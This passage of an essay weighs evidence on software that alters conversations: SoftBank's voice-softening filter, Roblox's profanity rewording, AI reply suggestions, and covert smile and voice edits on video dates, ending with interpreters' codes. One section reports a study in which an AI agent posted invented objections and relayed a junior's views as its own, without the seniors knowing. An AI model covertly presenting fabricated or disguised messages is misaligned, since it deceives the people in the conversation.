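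Softening might even help the caller. Kitamura (北村, 2026), in *音声感情プロソディ操作が対話コミュニケーションに及ぼす影響*, altered the emotional tone of people's voices while they talked in pairs. Making a voice sound more positive made the conversation more enjoyable and improved impressions of the speaker, particularly when both people were the same sex. A worker who likes a caller better may try harder to help him. But these pairs weren't arguing about a bill, and softening a caller's voice could also make him sound less urgent.

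A SoftBank official told Asia News Network that harassment is often difficult to separate from legitimate complaints, and that removing only the upsetting part therefore works well. This is a good argument against letting software cut callers off, but it also means that SoftVoice will soften legitimate complaints along with the abuse. SoftBank's *Our Approach to Customer Harassment* calls verbal abuse and excessive demands by the company's own customers "very rare". Ordinary angry complaints are surely more common, so most of the callers whose voices SoftVoice softens probably have a legitimate complaint.

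### Two angry callers

Suppose a woman calls because her father's home oxygen machine has failed. Twice a worker has promised that someone would call back, and nobody did. She shouts, "I've called three times and it still isn't working!" She is frightened and thinks her voice makes the urgency obvious, so she doesn't mention that the spare cylinder will run out tonight.

With SoftVoice on, the worker hears an annoyed customer following up on a repair. The caller still mentions the failed machine and the three calls, so a careful worker would ask about the father's oxygen, but a tired one might book the next free appointment, on Thursday. The filter spares the worker a few seconds of shouting but could put the father in danger. Fear, like anger, tends to make voices higher and louder, and SoftBank has published nothing on whether its software can tell them apart.

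A company shouldn't need to hear shouting before it replaces an oxygen machine, because a polite daughter with the same problem would then wait longer. Ranking calls by the device and the number of earlier calls would serve both women better. But a company that did this would probably have rung back after the first call. In a note to a republished article by Edwards (2024), *SoftBank plans to cancel out angry customer voices using AI*, an editor makes the related objection that softening lets a company avoid the harder job of improving its products and practices. When shouting no longer bothers the staff, the company has one less reason to fix the problems that cause it.

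Suppose a man calls about a refund that reached his account last week. The worker confirms the payment, and he agrees that he has it. He then spends twenty minutes screaming that she is stupid and demanding that she apologise again. She can learn nothing from his anger that she could act on, so softening it takes away nothing he has a right to. It helps her immediately, but she still hears every insult, and warning him and then ending the call would help her more.

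Even here, the filter should leave some speech unchanged. If the man says "I know where your office is", his tone may be what makes it a threat. A worker who hears the sentence in a mild voice might not report it.

### Protecting the worker at less cost to the caller

The worker could control the filter herself. Notebookcheck describes the prototype as working with a single click, so she could listen to the caller first and soften the voice once she understood what was wrong. She would hear the daughter's warning, and the man with the refund would become bearable after a minute. But she would still have to hear the start of the abuse and decide whether to turn on the filter while somebody was shouting at her. An employer could also take the choice away by telling everyone to leave the filter on. SoftBank didn't say in its launch announcement who controls the switch in the finished product.

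Another option is to soften the sound but show the anger on the worker's screen, so that she knows the caller is shouting without having to listen to it. SoftBank's press release of May 2024, quoted by Verdict, described the technology as using "emotion recognition", so the software may already produce something that the screen could display. EU law has specific rules for emotion recognition. A label reading "angry" could also make the worker defensive when the caller is in fact terrified. It would be safer to show how much the filter has changed the voice and how many times the person has already called, and let her draw her own conclusion.

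The company could also tell the caller that software is changing his voice, but it isn't clear that anyone does. Neither SoftBank's announcement nor the report by Asia News Network mentions such a notice. SoftBank sells the service to other companies, which answer their own phones. The automated warnings tell a caller that he has been abusive or has talked for too long, not that he sounds calmer than he is. A reader quoted by SoraNews24 in 2024 raised the question as a joke, asking whether callers would get a warning that the company was altering the call "to make you cuter".

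A notice could be as short as "Our staff may hear your voice in a softer tone, so please tell us if your problem is urgent." The daughter would then know to mention the spare cylinder. Some callers would take offence, and a few, knowing that shouting no longer worked, might choose crueller words, which the worker would hear in full.

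## Rewording text chats: Roblox's automatic rewriting and assistants that ask first

Unlike a live voice filter, software that edits text chats has a natural moment to ask permission, because the sender finishes a message before anyone else reads it. The software can offer a different wording and let the sender decide, or it can change the message without asking. Roblox, an online platform where people, many of them children, play games built by other users, has changed messages without asking since March 2026. When a player swears in chat, the other players see a milder version.

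### What Roblox changes

Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* gives the example of a player who types "Hurry tf up!" Other players now see "Hurry up!" when previously they would have seen a row of hash marks. Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the software has reworded the message.

For now, the software rewords only profanity, and only in chat inside games. Players must pass an age check to use that chat, and can talk only to people in similar age groups and to contacts that Roblox calls Trusted Connections. The rewording works in every language that Roblox's automatic translation supports. A player who swears still breaks the rules, even though other players never see the word. According to Roblox's *Why am I getting warnings in chat?*, repeat offenders first get a warning and then lose the ability to send messages, for longer each time. Roblox may let adults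 who have passed an age check swear in some restricted games.

Small, specialised models check the messages first. They are good at finding words on a list but bad at recognising new slang, so they pass uncertain cases to a much larger model, which handles context better but is too slow to check every message. Roblox says that this has cut the number of attempts to share or ask for personal information that its filters miss by a factor of 20. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the replacement wording.

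Roblox also reports a 5% fall in filtered messages and a 6% fall in penalties resulting from abuse reports. Both figures come from 2025 experiments with warnings and time-outs, before the rewording existed, and the announcement gives no results for the rewording. The 5% is hard to interpret even as evidence for the warnings. Players in a time-out can't send any messages, so the number of filtered messages would fall a little even if nobody had learned to be more polite.

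### Is a reworded message better than a row of hash marks?

Roblox imagines a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster behind him. The old filter would show the friend only hash marks, whereas a reworded warning would reach him in time. That is better for both players and for Roblox, which wants games to flow and hopes to stop using hash marks entirely.

Compared with an unfiltered chat, the reworded message loses some of its force. Teammates who read "Hurry tf up!" can tell that the sender is annoyed or that the situation is desperate, but they might not get that from "Hurry up!" SoftVoice removes the same kind of information from a caller's voice. But Roblox's players at least get a notice, so they can guess that the original was stronger. Notebookcheck also points out that the edit isn't hidden from the other players.

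The main objection to rewording is that it puts words under a player's name that the player didn't write. The old filter's hash marks only removed words, so a mistake could make a message unreadable but couldn't attribute a false one to the sender. Roblox admits that it "won't always rephrase things perfectly". With "Hurry up!" this hardly matters. But suppose a girl types that another player has just called her something obscene, and the software changes the obscenity to "silly". Her friend would see a notice that the wording had changed, but not how much, and might think she was making a fuss about nothing. Hash marks would have hidden the insult too, but they would have made it obvious that it was bad enough to block.

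Roblox could reduce this problem by leaving the hash marks in place when a player is quoting someone else, or when the software has low confidence that its rewrite keeps the meaning. That would conflict with the company's aim of phasing them out.

Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* focuses more on the risk of who might copy the idea. A government that wanted "social harmony" could reword messages to make them more conformist and show the new version only to other people, so that the writer never found out. Roblox notifies the sender too, and a copy of its system without that notice would be much more dangerous. One Techdirt reader adds that software could also turn a harmless remark into a threat, and that the police might then believe the log. Any platform that rewords messages therefore has a good reason to keep the originals.

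Another reader thinks the rewording teaches children that swearing at people has no effect. Roblox instead expects players to learn acceptable language by seeing it. Either could be right. Warnings and time-outs still give players a reason to stop swearing, but the rewording removes another reason, because swearing no longer fills their messages with hash marks and makes them impossible to understand.

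A player who dislikes the new wording can avoid it only by not swearing, since the announcement doesn't mention any way to withdraw a reworded message or ask for hash marks instead. Roblox does say it will work on more user controls. It also consulted a council of teenagers, two of whom praise the feature in the announcement, but a company is unlikely to publish criticism of its own feature there.

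*Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, November 2026) reported that the platform could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats but still couldn't moderate Arabic well. Roblox had switched chat off completely in the United Arab Emirates, so players there had no messages to reword.

### Suggestions in an argument about guns

Assistants that ask first have been studied for longer, and the best-known experiment used GPT-3, a now very old language model. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans with people who disagreed with them about gun laws and asked them to chat in October 2022. In half of the experiment, one person in each pair had an assistant, which intervened on that person's first message of more than four words and on every second turn after that.

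Each time, the assistant held back the message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point to show that the sender had understood it. Another acknowledged the partner's view without agreeing, for example with "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The third only made the message more polite. The sender could pick one, edit it, or send the original message.

People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, according to the paper, although its counts seem inconsistent. It reports 1,798 accepted suggestions in one place and 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, in another. The accepted versions contained more agreement, acknowledgement and hedging than the originals but covered the same topics.

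The partners benefited most. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Their willingness to respect their opponents' right to argue their views also rose by about 2.5 points, and by about 6 points in conversations that ran to the full four suggestions. The people who received suggestions didn't rate the conversation significantly higher, which makes sense, because their partners had no such help. But their respect for their opponents rose about as much as their partners' did.

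Neither person's opinion about guns changed more than it did in ordinary chats. This is reassuring, since a tool that made people feel understood could also be good for persuading them. But when Argyle and colleagues contacted the participants again nearly three months later, they found no remaining benefits.

It's less clear whether partners were right to feel understood. The software wrote sentences like "I can see you care a lot about this issue" and the sender clicked on them, but a partner who reads that sentence will assume that the sender noticed this and thought it worth saying. Partners may still have been right, because the sender had to read the sentence and could have refused to send it, and the rise in senders' respect suggests that some of them meant it. But the article mentions a tutorial only for the person with the assistant, and doesn't discuss whether partners knew that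 software had helped.

### Suggested replies, and the cost of seeming to use them

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, 2023) studied a simpler tool, the short "smart replies" that messaging apps offer as buttons. They asked 219 pairs of online workers to discuss a policy issue, and gave Google's suggested replies to both partners, one or neither. Participants could not see which of their partner's messages had come from a button.

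People who choose to use suggested replies may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Because the buttons were randomly assigned, Hohenstein and colleagues could instead compare people whose partners had them with people whose partners didn't, and they used the difference to infer the effect of using the replies.

Suggested replies made up about 14% of messages, and having them available increased messages per minute by about 10%. The more of them a person used, the more cooperative and likeable the partner found that person. The messages partners wrote themselves also became more positive.

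The sender benefited here by typing less and making a better impression. The partner probably benefited too, from a friendlier conversation, though some of the warmth came from Google. Having the buttons made people seem less dominant but didn't make them think better of their partners, so only the sender gained goodwill.

After the conversation, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked people how often they thought their partners had used them. The more use people suspected, the worse they rated their partners. These suspicions correlated only weakly (0.22) with actual use, so some people probably got low ratings because of replies they had typed themselves.

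This second result is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who has had a dull conversation with a curt stranger may decide afterwards that the stranger was using suggested replies. But the result fits other research. *Human 2.0?*, a review of studies on AI and relationships, concludes that readers object less to the AI itself than to the sender having handed over the personal effort. That would explain why a suggested apology is more offensive than a suggested "See you at 6".

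Together, the two results give senders a reason to use suggestions without saying so. The benefits Hohenstein and colleagues measured came from conversations in which readers couldn't identify the suggested messages, so we don't know how much of the goodwill would remain if those messages were labeled.

### What happened to customers and support workers

In a much larger test, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) followed 5,172 customer support workers at a company that sells business software. Over several months from late 2020, the company introduced an assistant that suggested replies based on what its best workers had written. Keegan reports in *Finally, hard data on a real-world AI business use case* that productivity rose by 15% on average, and rose most among less experienced workers.

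Customers were also more polite to the workers and asked for a manager less often. The improvement was largest for workers with below-average skill and experience, though Keegan doesn't say how large it was. The researchers had regularly seen customers swear and type in capitals, so there was a lot to improve.

This is a better way to protect a worker from anger than SoftVoice, at least where it works, because the customer seems to have less to be angry about. His messages reach the worker exactly as he typed them, so she can tell if he is still furious.

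The workers in other countries also sounded more like native speakers of American English in their chats. Customers may therefore have been more polite partly because they took the workers for Americans, which is the same uncomfortable explanation as in accent conversion. Or the answers may have been clearer and more useful. Keegan's account doesn't separate the two explanations.

A more recent experiment suggests that the customer's gain can be rather superficial. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which randomly gave some support workers an assistant. It diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution as a ready-made message, which workers could send, edit or ignore. These workers finished chats faster and got higher ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as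 often as before.

So on average, customers enjoyed the conversation more but were no more likely to have their problem solved. A more pleasant conversation is still worth something, and faster service helps someone waiting for a refund. But a company that looked only at ratings would overestimate how much its customers had gained. According to Ni and colleagues' summary of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, neither customer satisfaction nor the share of problems solved changed much on average, so most of that gain went to the company and its workers.

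Some workers at Alibaba did worse with the assistant, which the averages don't show. Workers whose ratings had been in the top fifth got lower ratings when they used it, and more of their customers got in touch again. Workers there handle several chats at once, and these top workers spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant. They were free to ignore it, and apparently they and their customers would have been better off if they had. But being able to refuse suggestions doesn't help workers much if they can't tell that the suggestions are making their work worse.

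Customers also sent shorter messages, fewer pictures and more brief replies like "yes, OK". The assistant may have saved them the trouble of explaining, but a customer who gets a confident diagnosis early might also agree to it before mentioning the detail that would have changed it. The rate of repeat contacts stayed steady, which suggests that this didn't do much harm overall.

### When the sender approves the message but not the wording

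In some designs, the sender decides whether to speak and the software words the message. The AI that Lee and colleagues tested worked this way when it presented a junior's private objections as its own to three seniors. It also posted objections that it had made up, so that the seniors couldn't tell whether a real person disagreed with them. The seniors didn't know that the private channel existed.

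The juniors in the experiment had good reason to be careful, because the seniors decided together whether the junior deserved a bonus, and everyone's messages carried the label "Senior", "Junior" or "AI Agent". An anonymous way to speak should therefore have appealed to the juniors.

On a seven-point scale, juniors rated their psychological safety, meaning how free they felt to disagree, at 4.25 without the AI and 3.17 when it passed on their views. They also felt more marginalised and less influential. They typed more text, though not more messages, but that increase disappeared under a stricter statistical test. Only 12 juniors used this version, so the exact numbers may not mean much, but the drop in safety was large.

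The interviews suggest why. The seniors knew the messages came from an AI and gave them little weight. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. This was worse for juniors whose own arguments were in those messages than seeing the seniors ignore objections the AI had generated itself. When the AI posted only its own objections, juniors were more satisfied than with no AI, because it challenged the seniors and the juniors had nothing personal at stake.

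The seniors also lost the chance to take a colleague's objection seriously, because they dismissed it thinking it was a computer's. The groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time.

Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender preview, edit and approve the text, and choose when to post it. This would help with some of the complaints. One junior said the AI had put an idea too formally, and another found it hard to make a point at the right time because the AI spoke only every eight turns. But the seniors would still have ignored the AI's message even if a junior had approved every word. To fix that, the AI would have to say it was speaking for a member of the group, and in a group with one junior, the seniors would soon work out who that was.

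### What approval settles, and what it doesn't

We can fairly treat a message as the sender's own if the sender has read it and chosen to send it. Getting the sender's approval therefore deals with the main objection to Roblox's rewording. A man who approves a polite sentence about gun laws can't complain later that the words were the software's, and the person he is talking to can hold him to them. The same goes for a support worker who approves a promise of a refund, although her approval means less if she has four other customers waiting.

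People don't always give the wording much thought. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues on political discussions, many participants used few suggestions or none, so they were clearly willing to refuse them. But they sent 96.3% of the suggestions they adopted without changing a word. They had only three minutes for each round, and a new suggestion arrived whenever someone in the group posted a message.

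Suggestions can steer people even when they approve every message. Huq and colleagues gave some participants an assistant instructed to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)" and others an assistant instructed to acknowledge other people's points and look for common ground. Both groups were equally free to edit or ignore the suggestions, but their discussions developed differently.

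After each round, people could move to another chat room. With the conciliatory assistant, the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room fell by 0.135, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the combative one, the average opinions of different rooms moved further apart than without an assistant. Participants rarely changed their minds, so the difference came mostly from who was willing to talk to whom.

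The software had to supply the sentences, because asking people to be conciliatory didn't work. In a later experiment, participants saw the same advice on their screens and wrote their own messages. They became slightly more positive, but the rooms stayed as segregated as before.

Huq and colleagues point out that more mixing isn't good if it keeps people in a room with someone who is harassing them. They measured how groups changed, not whether a particular sender or reader was better off. A participant who sent a friendly message may have been glad of the help, or may have wanted to make a sharper point but pressed the available button instead.

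Hohenstein and colleagues found something similar with much shorter suggestions. In their second experiment, 291 pairs chatted with positive suggested replies, negative ones, Google's usual ones or none. Conversations were more negative when the suggestions were negative. The difference in tone almost vanished when the researchers removed the suggested messages from the transcripts, so it came mostly from people sending those messages rather than from the suggestions affecting their mood. People chose which suggestions to send, but only from the set the designers gave them.

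Argyle and colleagues' result eases this worry somewhat, because their assistant's suggestions changed how people argued but not what they thought about guns. But they had designed the assistant to leave opinions alone. A designer with other aims could probably change opinions too, and the sender would see only reasonable sentences.

It would help if senders could approve the AI's strategy as well as its sentences. An app could ask at the start whether someone wants help making a case or getting along, and let anyone read the instructions it follows. A company could still lie about its instructions, but this would address the more ordinary case where nobody thought to ask senders what kind of help they wanted.

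Even when senders must approve a rewording, the reader can't tell whether the sender wrote a polite message, chose it from three options or pressed a button without looking. This matters most when the message is supposed to show effort or understanding, as with an apology or a sympathetic reply in an argument, and hardly at all for "Hurry up!" A label such as "The sender approved this wording, which an AI suggested" would at least let the reader credit the sender with making a choice. None of these experiments tested such a label. People rated partners lower when they merely suspected them of using AI, so some senders would probably rather do without the help than have it labeled.

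Roblox could borrow from the assistants that ask first. When a player swears, it could show a reworded message, such as "Hurry up!", on the sender's screen and wait for a tap before posting it. That is too slow when a monster is coming, so the software might instead post the reworded message at once and give the sender a few seconds to take it back. Players could then correct messages that had come out wrong, and if many of them took back the same rewording, Roblox would know the software had got it wrong.

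## Smiles and voices altered without the participants' knowledge

Someone who taps a suggested reply knows that software contributed to the conversation, but researchers have also tested what happens when neither person knows. In the experiment closest to a live filter, software changed how much people appeared to smile on video dates, and this affected how attracted they felt to each other.

### Sixty video dates

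For *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) recruited 31 single heterosexual people aged 20 to 27 for a real speed-dating event held over video. Each date lasted four minutes, and people could talk about anything. Most had four dates, but one woman didn't turn up, so there were 60 dates in all.

The software tracked each person's face and reshaped the mouth to increase or decrease the smile. It shifted the smile by a constant amount, so a woman who smiled at a joke still smiled, but more broadly or more faintly. An experimenter adjusted the strength at the start until the change was visible but subtle. People saw their partner's altered face, not their own. The platform, which Arias-Sarah (2023) describes in *DuckSoup*, is free software and records both the original and the altered video, so the researchers could compare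 what people did with what their partners saw.

The design gave each person one date in each of four conditions. The software increased both people's smiles, reduced both, or increased one person's and reduced the other's, with a separate condition for each direction. Before each date, people looked at a photograph of their partner and answered four questions on a seven-point scale. They predicted whether they would want to see the partner again, whether the partner would want to see them, and how good the conversation would be, and rated how much the partner was smiling. They answered the same questions after the date, and the analysis used the change in their answers.

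### What the altered smiles did

People thought their partners liked them more when the software had increased the partner's smile. The difference was 0.33 points after adjusting for differences between raters. Yet they didn't rate those partners as smiling significantly more, so they seem to have inferred liking from the smile without noticing that it was bigger.

People most wanted to see each other again when the software had increased both smiles, and significantly more than when it had increased one and reduced the other. A partner's bigger smile by itself had only a borderline effect on attraction. Matching smiles also made for better conversations, and even pairs whose smiles had both been reduced rated their conversations significantly higher than mismatched pairs did.

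Arias-Sarah and colleagues had expected the artificial smiles to spread, but found no evidence that people copied them. People's real smiles rose and fell together most closely when the software reduced both partners' smiles. The researchers suggest that people may try harder to build rapport with a partner who looks unimpressed.

Men's voices also changed. Their formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that help give a voice its character, were higher when they talked to a woman whose smile had been increased than when they talked to one whose smile had been reduced. The first formant was about 46 hertz higher. Their pitch didn't change significantly, and women's formants showed no such effect.

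The University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024) calls the effect of the smiles "so powerful" that it also influenced how people spoke and mirrored each other. A third of a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it may be enough to sway a dater who is undecided about a second date.

### What 31 people can and can't show

The experiment had some strengths that small studies can lack. The researchers set the conditions themselves, and most participants went through all four, so the analysis could compare each person's ratings across dates. The researchers had calculated that 33 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The results for attraction and conversation quality were well beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance.

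The voice results are weaker. They come from 15 men and 16 women, and their p-values are only just below the usual 5% cut-off, which can happen by chance when a study tests several measures. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because a smaller effect wouldn't have reached significance. Even if every result is right, four minutes of flirting between people in their twenties is poor evidence of how a smile filter would affect a job interview or an argument over a bill.

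A bigger problem for judging filters is that the software altered every date. Without unaltered dates for comparison, the experiment can't show whether boosting both smiles increased attraction or mismatched smiles reduced it. It also can't show whether men raised their formants to sound friendly to smiling women or lowered them to sound more attractive to unsmiling ones, the two explanations that Arias-Sarah and colleagues suggest. A few dates with the filter off would have helped to separate these possibilities.

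A larger replication would help too. The University of Glasgow staff page *Dr Pablo Arias*, which lists his publications up to October 2026, doesn't include one. He co-wrote two related papers that year, about how people judge whether someone is responding to them and which facial movements make speakers look confident. There isn't much other research. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* found only two earlier studies of how emotions spread between two people on a video call, and in one of them the 52 participants were actually talking to recordings. A recording can't react to an altered smile, so a study that uses recordings can't show how the change affects the rest of a conversation.

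### How an edit gets back to the speaker

Suppose a filter widens a woman's smile on a date. The man thinks she likes him and talks more warmly. She hears his unaltered voice and concludes that he is a warm person. She may then become warmer herself, which he will take as confirmation that she likes him. Software that changes only her face can therefore affect what both of them say and feel.

The dating experiment supports this account, because attraction depended partly on what the software did to a person's own face. When the software increased their partners' smiles, participants were more attracted to their partners if their own smiles were also increased than if they were reduced. Participants couldn't see their own altered faces, so unless the result was a fluke, the difference must have come from something their partners did. Arias-Sarah and colleagues couldn't identify what that was.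 Partners don't seem to have copied the smiles, and changes in the men's voices could explain at most half of the effect, since the women's voices didn't change.

This makes it hard for either person to work out what has happened. The man reacts sensibly to what he sees, and the woman reacts sensibly to him. Similarly, a caller who doesn't know that SoftVoice has softened his shouting may take the worker's calm for indifference.

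Listeners can also be confidently wrong about why they reacted. *The shallow of your smile* (Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which pretend patients rang an emergency medical line. When software made a caller's voice more dominant, doctors responded more urgently, but they attributed this to the medical situation, not the voice. If asked, those doctors would have wrongly said that the voice had not influenced them.

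So checking a filter's fidelity one sentence at a time isn't enough. Even if each altered sentence is very close to the original and the replies aren't altered at all, the conversation could still go differently than it would have without the filter.

### Hearing your own voice altered

An edit can also affect speakers more directly if they hear it. Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states in a congruent direction*, describe how they secretly made people's voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid as they spoke. According to Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*, about 100 people read a short story aloud while listening to themselves through headphones, and rated their emotions before and afterwards. Their moods moved towards the emotion in the altered voice. The researchers also measured skin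 conductance, which changes with sweating, so the evidence isn't only self-reported.

The great majority of participants didn't realise their voices had been altered. The researchers conclude that people work out their own feelings partly by listening to how they sound, as they would with someone else.

A follow-up suggests that this works only on people who don't notice. Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, asked 48 people to read out 36 emotional situations, such as receiving good or bad news, and talk about how they would feel. The software made their voices happier in a third of the trials, sadder in a third and left them unchanged in the rest, so this experiment did have an unedited baseline. The software switched direction frequently, which made the changes easier to notice. Seventeen people (35%)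 noticed, compared with 14% in the original experiment.

The 31 who didn't notice expected to feel slightly better when their voices sounded happier. A sadder voice made them less sure how they would feel, but didn't make them expect to feel worse. Neither effect was significant among the people who noticed. So the follow-up confirms only part of the original finding. The people who noticed may also have differed in other ways, such as being better at telling sounds apart.

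Call-centre workers and their customers don't hear their own filtered voices, so this route wouldn't normally affect them. But if people discount a happy voice once they realise software produced it, they might also discount a partner's smile after being told about a filter. Noticing a change in your own voice is different from being told about a change in someone else's face, though, and the dating experiment couldn't test disclosure because none of its participants knew about the filter.

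### Consent, and finding out afterwards

The daters gave written consent to take part, and an ethics board approved the experiment. But the daters couldn't have given informed consent to the smile filter, because the experiment depended on their not knowing about it. Psychologists often deal with this problem by explaining the deception afterwards.

Arias-Sarah and colleagues first checked whether participants had noticed the filter, using three increasingly specific questions. They asked about picture and sound quality, then whether the video link had let people make a fair impression on each other. Finally, they told participants that software had altered the smiles of some randomly chosen partners while other conversations had been "perfectly natural", and asked which kind they thought theirs had been. This was untrue, since every conversation had been altered, but it left participants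 free to answer either way. They found no sign in the answers, comments or transcripts of the dates that anyone had consciously detected the filter.

After the dates, the researchers told everyone that they had subtly altered the faces, and that people could blame the software for anything uncomfortable that had happened. This was considerate, because someone who thought a partner had been cold might otherwise have blamed the partner or themselves. But these were real dates, and people could contact their partners afterwards, so an explanation like this is most useful if it comes before they decide whom to contact. People who talk through a commercial filter may never get such an explanation.

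### What 303 people said they would accept

Guerouaou and colleagues surveyed 303 people living in France to find out whether they would mind. Their average age was 26, and most were university students. They read 12 short stories about MyVoicePlus, an imaginary device that changes the emotion in a voice as someone speaks. The researchers told them that a start-up was considering selling it and that their answers would influence the decision. About half read stories in which they used the device. The rest read the same stories, but with a stranger using it while talking to them.

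In one story, a depressed patient uses the device to sound more enthusiastic with family. In others, a politician uses it to try to gain followers, a waiter to try to get bigger tips, and call-centre workers to make angry customers less tiring to listen to. In some stories, people listen to their own altered voices, as in the earlier experiments.

People rated each use from 1, totally unacceptable, to 9, totally acceptable. The average was 6.49 when everyone involved knew about the device. The other averages show what made a difference:

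| What people judged | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Used as a treatment | 6.7 |
| Used to improve on normal abilities | 6.2 |
| Reduces anxiety | 6.8 |
| Reduces anger | 6.5 |
| Adds a smile | 6.3 |
| Hidden from the people the user talks to | 6.08 |
| Hidden from the user | 3.3 |

Treating anxiety scored highest, at 7.17. People preferred devices that change how the user sounds to others over devices that change what the user hears. This counts slightly against filters on the listener's side, even though changing only what the user hears might seem to affect other people less.

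It made no significant difference whether people imagined using the device or talking to someone who did. The researchers contrast this unusual result with attitudes towards self-driving cars. People approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save pedestrians, but would rather not ride in one.

According to the article's summary, the only real obstacle to these filters is applying them to a speaker who doesn't know. But respondents rejected something narrower, a doctor or life coach hiding the device's effect from the person wearing it, so the result isn't a verdict against secretly softening callers' voices. In the call-centre story, the worker is the user and the customer is one of the "people the user talks to". On average, respondents found it acceptable that these people were not told, but that average covers all 12 stories, not the call centre alone.

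The survey still gives employers less support than it seems to. In each story a doctor or a life coach had recommended the device, so people weren't judging an employer that installs it to save money. They also read, in the questions about secrecy, that hiding the device would make it work much better. The article describes this as lying, but the French questions used *cacher*, "to hide", which is easier to approve of. Guerouaou and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't representative and that people may react differently to a story than to the real device.

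Aucouturier is also scientific adviser to Alta Voce, a start-up that works on changing voices, as the article discloses. The researchers still warn in CNRS News' *The unforeseen acceptance of deepfakes* that the technology could increase discrimination, for example when companies use it to neutralise the foreign accents of customer service workers.

### The comparison with makeup and good manners

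One defence of these filters is that people have always managed the impressions they make. Daters wear makeup and choose flattering lighting, and waiters smile at customers they dislike. People rarely announce this, and nobody expects to be told about it afterwards.

This is a good defence of filters that people apply to themselves. A nervous job applicant who uses software to steady her voice is doing much the same as one who practises in front of a mirror for a week. She knows what the interviewer is hearing, and she can stop. Her steady voice might mislead him about how she copes with pressure, but so might the practice. Ordinary self-presentation can also do harm. A patient with a naturally commanding voice may well get the same unfair priority from an emergency doctor as the callers with software-altered voices.

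The comparison with makeup fails when someone else runs the filter in secret. A woman who wears makeup on a date knows roughly what the man is seeing, and can allow for it if he seems keen. She can't do that if software widens her smile without her knowledge. The filter also changes what she appears to be telling him, which makeup mostly doesn't. If she is losing interest and lets her smile fade as a polite way of showing it, the filter would put some of the smile back, and the dating experiment suggests that the man would then overestimate how much she likes him.

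Third parties already shape impressions without software. Restaurants dim the lights partly because people look better that way, and employers tell waiters to smile. But the diners can see that the lights are low, and the waiter knows that he is smiling and can stop if a customer becomes unpleasant. Arias-Sarah and colleagues distinguish filters that control how others see you, filters that control how you see others, and filters that let a third party secretly control how two people see each other. They built the third kind, which they call "the most dystopic scenario".

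Even filters that people choose for themselves could harm other people. Viewers who know that smile filters are common might trust real smiles less. Guerouaou and colleagues also worry that people will start to blame each other for emotions they used to excuse, and imagine someone asking, "why didn't you put stress-control on?" An applicant who prefers to use her own shaky voice might then have to explain why.

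## Human interpreters and relay operators: existing rules for a go-between

Unlike the people on the video dates, people who talk through an interpreter know there is a go-between. Courts and professional bodies have written detailed rules about what a go-between may do to someone else's words. These rules cover most of what conversation filters change, including tone and rudeness.

### What the codes require

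Court interpreters have little freedom to change what people say. Under Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021), an interpreter is "not to tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements". The interpreter preserves obscene or scholarly language and passes on a witness's factual mistakes. If a lawyer's question seems too difficult for the witness, the interpreter doesn't simplify it, but the witness can ask for a simpler version. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gives much the same standard for contract interpreters in the federal courts.

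Interpreters don't have to translate word for word, and Indiana prohibits literal translations that distort the meaning. An interpreter replaces all the words and tries to keep everything else, whereas SoftVoice keeps the words and changes how they sound.

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American professional body, has similar rules for hospitals and clinics. Under its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), interpreters convey everything "without adding, omitting, or substituting" and keep the speaker's style, tone and level of formality.

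Conference interpreters seem to have more freedom than court interpreters to adjust a speaker's words. A glossary from the U.S. Courts describes them as adopting the speaker's delivery, tone and convictions, and often making "necessary adjustments to the speech". This description comes from courts, not conference interpreters, but the difference makes sense because a delegate giving a speech wants it to be well received, while a jury has to judge a witness partly by how she answers.

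Interpreters must also be impartial, whoever pays them. In Indiana, a court interpreter serves the court even when one side has hired her, and she can't work on a case that involves a friend or relative. The defendant should know if she works for the police. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) describes all the parties and witnesses as the interpreter's "clients" and forbids fees that depend on who wins. A filter vendor that will lose its contract unless calls get shorter has the kind of stake in the conversation that this rule forbids.

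The duty of confidentiality has exceptions. A medical interpreter can share what she learns with the team treating the patient, but with nobody else unless the patient agrees or the law requires it. A court interpreter in Indiana who learns of a threat of imminent harm should report it to an appropriate authority within the courts.

Interpreters also have to make clear when they are speaking for themselves. A court interpreter says "I" when she speaks for the witness, so in Indiana she calls herself "the interpreter" when she asks for a break. NCIHC suggests "I, the interpreter, did not understand". Listeners can then tell whose words they are hearing. A worker using SoftVoice hears one voice and can't tell how much of its calm comes from the software.

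### Must an interpreter pass on tone, insults and hesitation?

The codes clearly require medical interpreters to repeat everything, even insults. If a defendant shouts obscenities at a witness, Nevada Courts expect the interpreter to translate them all into English, even though this won't help the defence.

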